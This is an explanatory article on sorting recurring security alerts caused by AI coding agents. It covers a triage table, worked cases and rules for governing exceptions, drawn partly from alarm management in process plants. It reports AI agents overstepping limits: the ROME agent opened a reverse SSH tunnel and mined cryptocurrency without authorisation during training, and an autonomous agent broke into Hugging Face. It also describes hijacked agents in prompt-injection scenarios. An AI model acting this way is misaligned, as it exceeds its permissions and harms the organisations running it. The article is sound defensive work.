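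A fault in Codex in July shows how access makes an ordinary mistake more damaging. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most often, the model was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This typically happened when Codex had full access, without the sandbox or automated review.

Both companies combine review with restrictions. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing approvals, which narrows what an agent can do without review. In Codex, the sandbox handles most actions before the reviewer is involved. OpenAI uses sandboxing, review, separate agent identities and monitoring for its own long-running agents. In its Codex documentation, it advises users who see too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first" rather than have the reviewer keep approving them. For example,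 a user could give the agent write access to one more folder it regularly needs.

Reviewing each gstack cookie import could distinguish some cases that look identical to security software. If the user has asked the agent to import cookies for a particular site, the classifier can read that request, which would be missing if the instruction had come from a web page. But if the user has only asked the agent to test a page behind a login, an honest agent and a hijacked one could run the same import after the same request.

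Review also would not stop the recurring alert. Each approved import would still decrypt saved logins and trigger Creds_3b, and the analyst would not know the classifier had approved it unless the company told them. A separate test login would end those harmless alerts, and the company could then reserve review for the unusual tasks that still need a real account.

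## Deciding whether the alert or the deployment is at fault

Process plants face a similar decision when an alarm will not clear. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives three causes for alarms that stay on the display for more than 24 hours. The equipment may be broken or out of service, or the operator's corrective action may not work. Only the third cause is a fault in the alarm, whose limit may need to vary with the plant's operating state.

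A security team can sort a recurring alert by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first one that gives an outcome.

| Question | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the rule match what its author wrote it for? | No | Repair the rule or the data it reads |
| 2. Which component caused the event, and on whose instructions? | Unknown or unauthorised | Investigate |
| 3. Would the action be dangerous in an attacker's hands? | No | Add an exclusion |
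| 4. Does the task need the action? | No | Narrow the permission |
| 5. Can a feature that an attacker cannot imitate separate the harmless cases from an attack? | Yes | Add a precise exclusion |
| | No | Accept the risk on record, or take the task away from the agent |

The questions build on the four conditions for a design flaw and on advice from Sophos, Elastic and others. They are not an established standard, and nobody has tested how consistently analysts would answer them. They are meant for recurring alerts. If there are signs of an attack in progress, the team should contain it before working through the questions.

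### How to answer the questions

Every alert matches its rule's formula, so the first question is what the rule's author wanted to catch. The rule's description and the attack that prompted it show this better than the formula does. If the rule relied on a clue that has since become common in harmless work, it needs repair.

Surapani and colleagues argue that, besides checking an agent's credential, someone has to establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and who passed that authority on. Security records often can't show this if the agent runs under the user's own account.

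The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. It also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running.

A separate identity shows which agent acted, but not who directed it. In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. An investigation therefore has to cover the instructions the agent received as well as the program itself.

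The third question is what an attacker would gain from the action alone. A decrypted login is useful to anyone who obtains it. By contrast, one of Elastic's rules records every program that an AI tool starts, including git status, which lists changed files in a project. An attacker gains very little from that command, so even a fairly broad exclusion would add little risk.

When a system routinely takes a dangerous action that it doesn't need to take, the deployment is at fault. If developers and security staff disagree about whether the action is necessary, they can often settle the dispute by removing the permission on one machine for a week and seeing what fails. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people soon complain about a restriction that blocks legitimate work.

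The team should check whether each condition in a proposed exclusion would stop both ordinary malware and a hijacked agent. For example, a condition that names a program in a protected folder stops most malware but not a hijacked agent. A condition that requires an account reserved for one backup program can stop both, as long as the agent runs under a different account and cannot switch to the reserved one.

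For dangerous actions, the team asks whether the agent needs the access before asking whether harmless cases can be separated from harmful ones, because an exclusion leaves the danger in place. If the team found a good exclusion first, it might never ask whether the agent needed the access.

A team with hundreds of recurring alerts can start with the noisiest rules. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) says that 10 to 20 sources often produce most of a plant's alarms, sometimes as much as 80%. But the number of alerts doesn't measure danger, so a rare alert about exposed credentials may deserve attention sooner.

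### The ROME alerts

A wrong answer to the second question can misdirect an investigation, as a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba discovered. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how they built ROME, an AI agent mainly for programming. ROME was trained partly through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent could run code in sandboxes while attempting these tasks.

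Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional incident, perhaps caused by misconfigured limits on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

The violations then recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. No one had prompted the agent to take these actions, and the tasks did not require them.

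In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, an encrypted connection that lets someone outside connect back in, much like the tunnel on Elastic's Mac. The agent had also mined cryptocurrency on processors reserved for training.

The logs are stronger evidence than the timing. The team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, and with that many running, some episode would coincide with almost any alert by chance. The paper does not report how many alerts there were or how many episodes caused them.

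The alerts were neither false positives nor benign positives, because the firewall had detected real violations that nobody had authorised. According to the paper, the researchers took the alerts seriously from the start but misidentified their cause, whereas The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that they initially "wrote off" the alerts. If the researchers had assumed that the firewall was wrong and excluded the training servers, the tunnel and the mining could have continued without further alerts.

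The team responded by changing how it trained the model:

1. It gathered the logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not reliably interpret or audit.
2. It built a system that added traps to ordinary tasks. For example, a code-editing task might tempt the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. Other traps were in prompts, code repositories and descriptions of tools.
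3. It produced example solutions that avoided the traps, for use in later training.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also added tighter restrictions. The paper describes limits on each sandbox's network access, but as a general feature of the system rather than a response to the incident. Such limits matter because they can block unapproved addresses whatever the model has learned, while training only makes it less likely to open a tunnel. Once the investigation had identified the agent as the cause, the fourth question would have led to the same remedy, since no task needed the tunnel.

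Sometimes a defender cannot fully identify the cause of an incident from its own records. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems through a malicious dataset. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind it. By 29 July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agent was OpenAI's and that OpenAI had confirmed break-ins to accounts on four services in total.

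### Four alerts and their outcomes

Three of the alerts Sophos described and one from Elastic's Mac each have a different outcome. A dash means an earlier answer already decided the outcome.

| Question | Old obfuscation rule | Browser credentials | Download switching | Agent's own login token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rule match its purpose? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cause known? | – | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
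| Is the action dangerous in an attacker's hands? | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Does the task need it? | – | No | – | Yes |
| Can a feature separate the cases? | – | – | – | Not completely |
| **Outcome** | **Repair the rule** | **Narrow the permission** | **Investigate** | **Accept the risk on record** |

Exec_16a is an old rule meant to catch disguised commands, but the agents weren't disguising anything, so the rule is at fault. Taking PowerShell away from the agents would have disrupted their work because of an outdated indicator.

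**Browser credentials.** Creds_3b worked as intended, and the decrypted cookies would be valuable to a thief. The chain of programs identified the gstack skill, and the user's choice of websites would show who wanted the import. The outcome therefore depends on the fourth question. The task rarely needs a login from the user's own browser, so the company should leave the rule unchanged and give the agent a test account instead of access to saved logins.

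The answer changes if the task needs a customer's real account. The company can then allow a login to that one site and record the remaining risk for as long as the work lasts.

**Download switching.** The records show that Codex ran certutil and then bitsadmin, but not why it tried to download Python. The user may have asked for it, the agent may have decided that a task required it, or a planted instruction may have started the sequence. The official Python address makes a planted instruction less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker may need a genuine copy of Python to run a malicious script. An analyst should read the session, including what the agent did in the ten minutes between its second attempt and the later ones.

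If the session shows an ordinary request, the analyst can move on to the remaining questions. The task needed Python but neither download tool, so the company could offer an approved source of software and keep both rules. It should also find out what Codex saw when the security software stopped the download, because an agent that sees only a failed command has no reason to treat the failure as a prohibition.

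Elastic's rule correctly recorded the command that read the agent's own login token, and Claude Code's documentation explains the cause. A thief could misuse the token, but the agent cannot work without a login, and the company using the agent cannot control how it fetches one.

An exclusion could apply only when Claude Code starts the command and the command reads that exact keychain entry. The alert would still catch most malware, but a hijacked agent could run the same command from its own shell. Nothing in the record completely distinguishes that from normal use, so the company has to accept the risk or stop using the agent. Accepting it is reasonable because the command exposes one replaceable login, whereas the gstack import can expose many. The event can stay in the background records, where an analyst will find it if something else on the machine looks wrong.

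These verdicts depend on the details of each deployment. For example, if the developer never needed Claude Code on that Mac, the answer to the fourth question would be no for the token, and the company could remove the program.

### Keeping exceptions under control

Exclusions and accepted risks both leave a dangerous action possible, so someone has to reconsider them later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observe that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it.

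ISA-18.2, a standard for managing alarms in process industries such as chemical production, sets formal rules for this problem. The Siemens article describes the 2009 edition, which the standards body ISA revised in 2016. That edition allows three ways of suppressing an alarm.

| Method | When staff use it | What keeps it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | An operator hides a less important alarm, for example to concentrate during an emergency | The alarm returns after a set time, and a display lists all shelved alarms |
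| Taking out of service | Staff turn off an alarm during repairs or testing | Staff record the reason and any interim alarm, then test the original before restoring it |
| Suppression by design | The system hides an alarm in a particular plant state | Staff review and approve the change before it takes effect |

The standard's target for alarms suppressed in any other way is zero. The control system should also record every alarm change made through the operators' screens, including who made it, when, and the old and new settings. A security team can adapt these rules by giving every exception an owner, an expiry date and a scheduled review.

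Each exclusion should have a named owner who can change what the agent is allowed to do, such as the head of the development team. A rule's maintainer usually can't, so they would have to defend the exclusion without being able to remove the need for it. Choosing an owner this way also means that the people who benefit from the access do the work of renewing it. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly tells organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk of an AI agent.

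An exception should have an expiry date, so that the alert returns unless someone acts, as a shelved alarm does. The guidance similarly recommends that permissions passed from one agent to another have an expiry timer and a record of who granted them. It also warns that if software checks a permission only at startup, an attacker can exploit that decision long after circumstances have changed.

Expiry dates can fail the way permission prompts do if owners renew every exception without reading it. Each renewal should therefore require new answers to the fourth and fifth questions. An owner who has to explain again why an agent needs the user's saved logins may find it easier to set up a test account.

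**A review that does not wait for an alert.** An exclusion stops the alert, but the security software may still store the underlying records. If so, the team can run the rule without its exclusions over the past month's records and see what they hid:

- If nothing matches, the exclusion is probably no longer needed.
- If the number of matches is about the same as before, the team can check a sample.
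- If matches have risen sharply or appeared on new machines, the team should investigate.

Siemens recommends periodically comparing a plant's live alarm settings with the approved list. The same comparison would reveal exclusions that someone added without recording them.

Some changes should bring the review forward. In the guidance's procurement scenario, the company assessed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents later began relying on its output. A new model can also justify an earlier review, because it may change how many harmless sessions a rule flags, as Leong found. A new tool or wider access is an equally good reason.

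An entry for the login token might look like this, with an invented owner and time limit:

```
exception:        Claude Code reads its own login token from the keychain
covers:           that keychain entry only, when Claude Code starts the command
remaining risk:   a hijacked agent could copy the token
owner:            head of developer tools
expires:          in 90 days, unless the owner renews it
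review early if:  the agent gets a new model, new tools or wider access,
                  or someone uses the token from another computer
```

In a plant, shelving a boiler's alarm does not cause the boiler to fail, but on a computer network, an attacker who knows about an exception can exploit it. A company should therefore restrict who can read its list of exceptions, and keep agents from reading or changing it. It is also unclear how much the standard improves safety. Siemens, which sells control systems, gives no figures in its article on whether plants that follow the standard have fewer accidents.

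### Tools that always look dangerous

Some necessary tools will always set off alerts. Backup software reads every file and works with disk snapshots, as ransomware does. Vulnerability scanners probe other machines for weaknesses, as intruders do. Removing these tools would make a company less safe, so a persistent alert about them isn't proof of a bad design.

This objection is correct, and it is the reason for the fifth question. A backup program passes the fourth question because its task requires broad access, but it is much easier to distinguish from an attacker than a coding agent is. It does the same job every night, can run under its own account and sends data to one place. It also copies text without following instructions in it, so a prompt injection cannot redirect it. An exclusion can require the exact program, the reserved account and the usual destination together. An attacker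 who takes over that account could still use the exclusion to avoid detection, so the account needs strong protection.

Industrial plants handle predictable alarms in a similar way. InTech (2019), an automation magazine, describes alarm systems that adjust to planned states such as startup and shutdown, partly by suppressing some alarms. A security team could exclude the alerts it expects during a scheduled scan. However, an attacker can wait for the scheduled time, so the exclusion should also name the scanner's address and account.

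Even when a deployment needs a tool, it rarely needs everything the tool can do. Backup software has to read files, but it doesn't need to be able to delete older backups. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an AI agent that installs security patches and is allowed to write anywhere on a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that should be able to order such work.

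The agent needs powerful access to install necessary patches, but it does not need to delete firewall logs. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, that a person review any request to delete them, and that credentials for powerful actions be issued only at the moment of use. With these limits, the agent could still install the patch, and an alert about an attempt to delete logs would be meaningful.

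A company can go further by separating the decision from the dangerous step. The agent could choose which approved patch to install and when, and a conventional program with a few fixed options could install it. Security staff could then write a precise exclusion for that program, and the agent would not need broad write access. This works less well for jobs that require improvisation, such as repairing a damaged server.

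Agents that defend networks are a harder case because they may have to examine malware or change security settings in ways that nobody can list in advance. In separate guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) suggests monitoring such agents live, raising alerts for unusual or unauthorised behaviour, logging what they do, and having a way to stop them. If an agent needs a dangerous tool, that is therefore a reason to watch its use of the tool more closely, even if some of the alerts will be harmless.

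Hugging Face had this kind of problem while investigating its break-in. Its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The filters had correctly recognised dangerous material, but the investigators needed to use that material to do their work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its systems. It reported the problem to the providers but did not conclude that the filters were a mistake.

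In a case like this, neither the alert nor the deployment is faulty. The task is dangerous, necessary and hard to distinguish from an attack, so someone has to decide whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk. The six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. By that standard, a company should give the patching job to conventional software. A company that gives it to an agent anyway should record the decision under the name of someone with the authority to reverse it.
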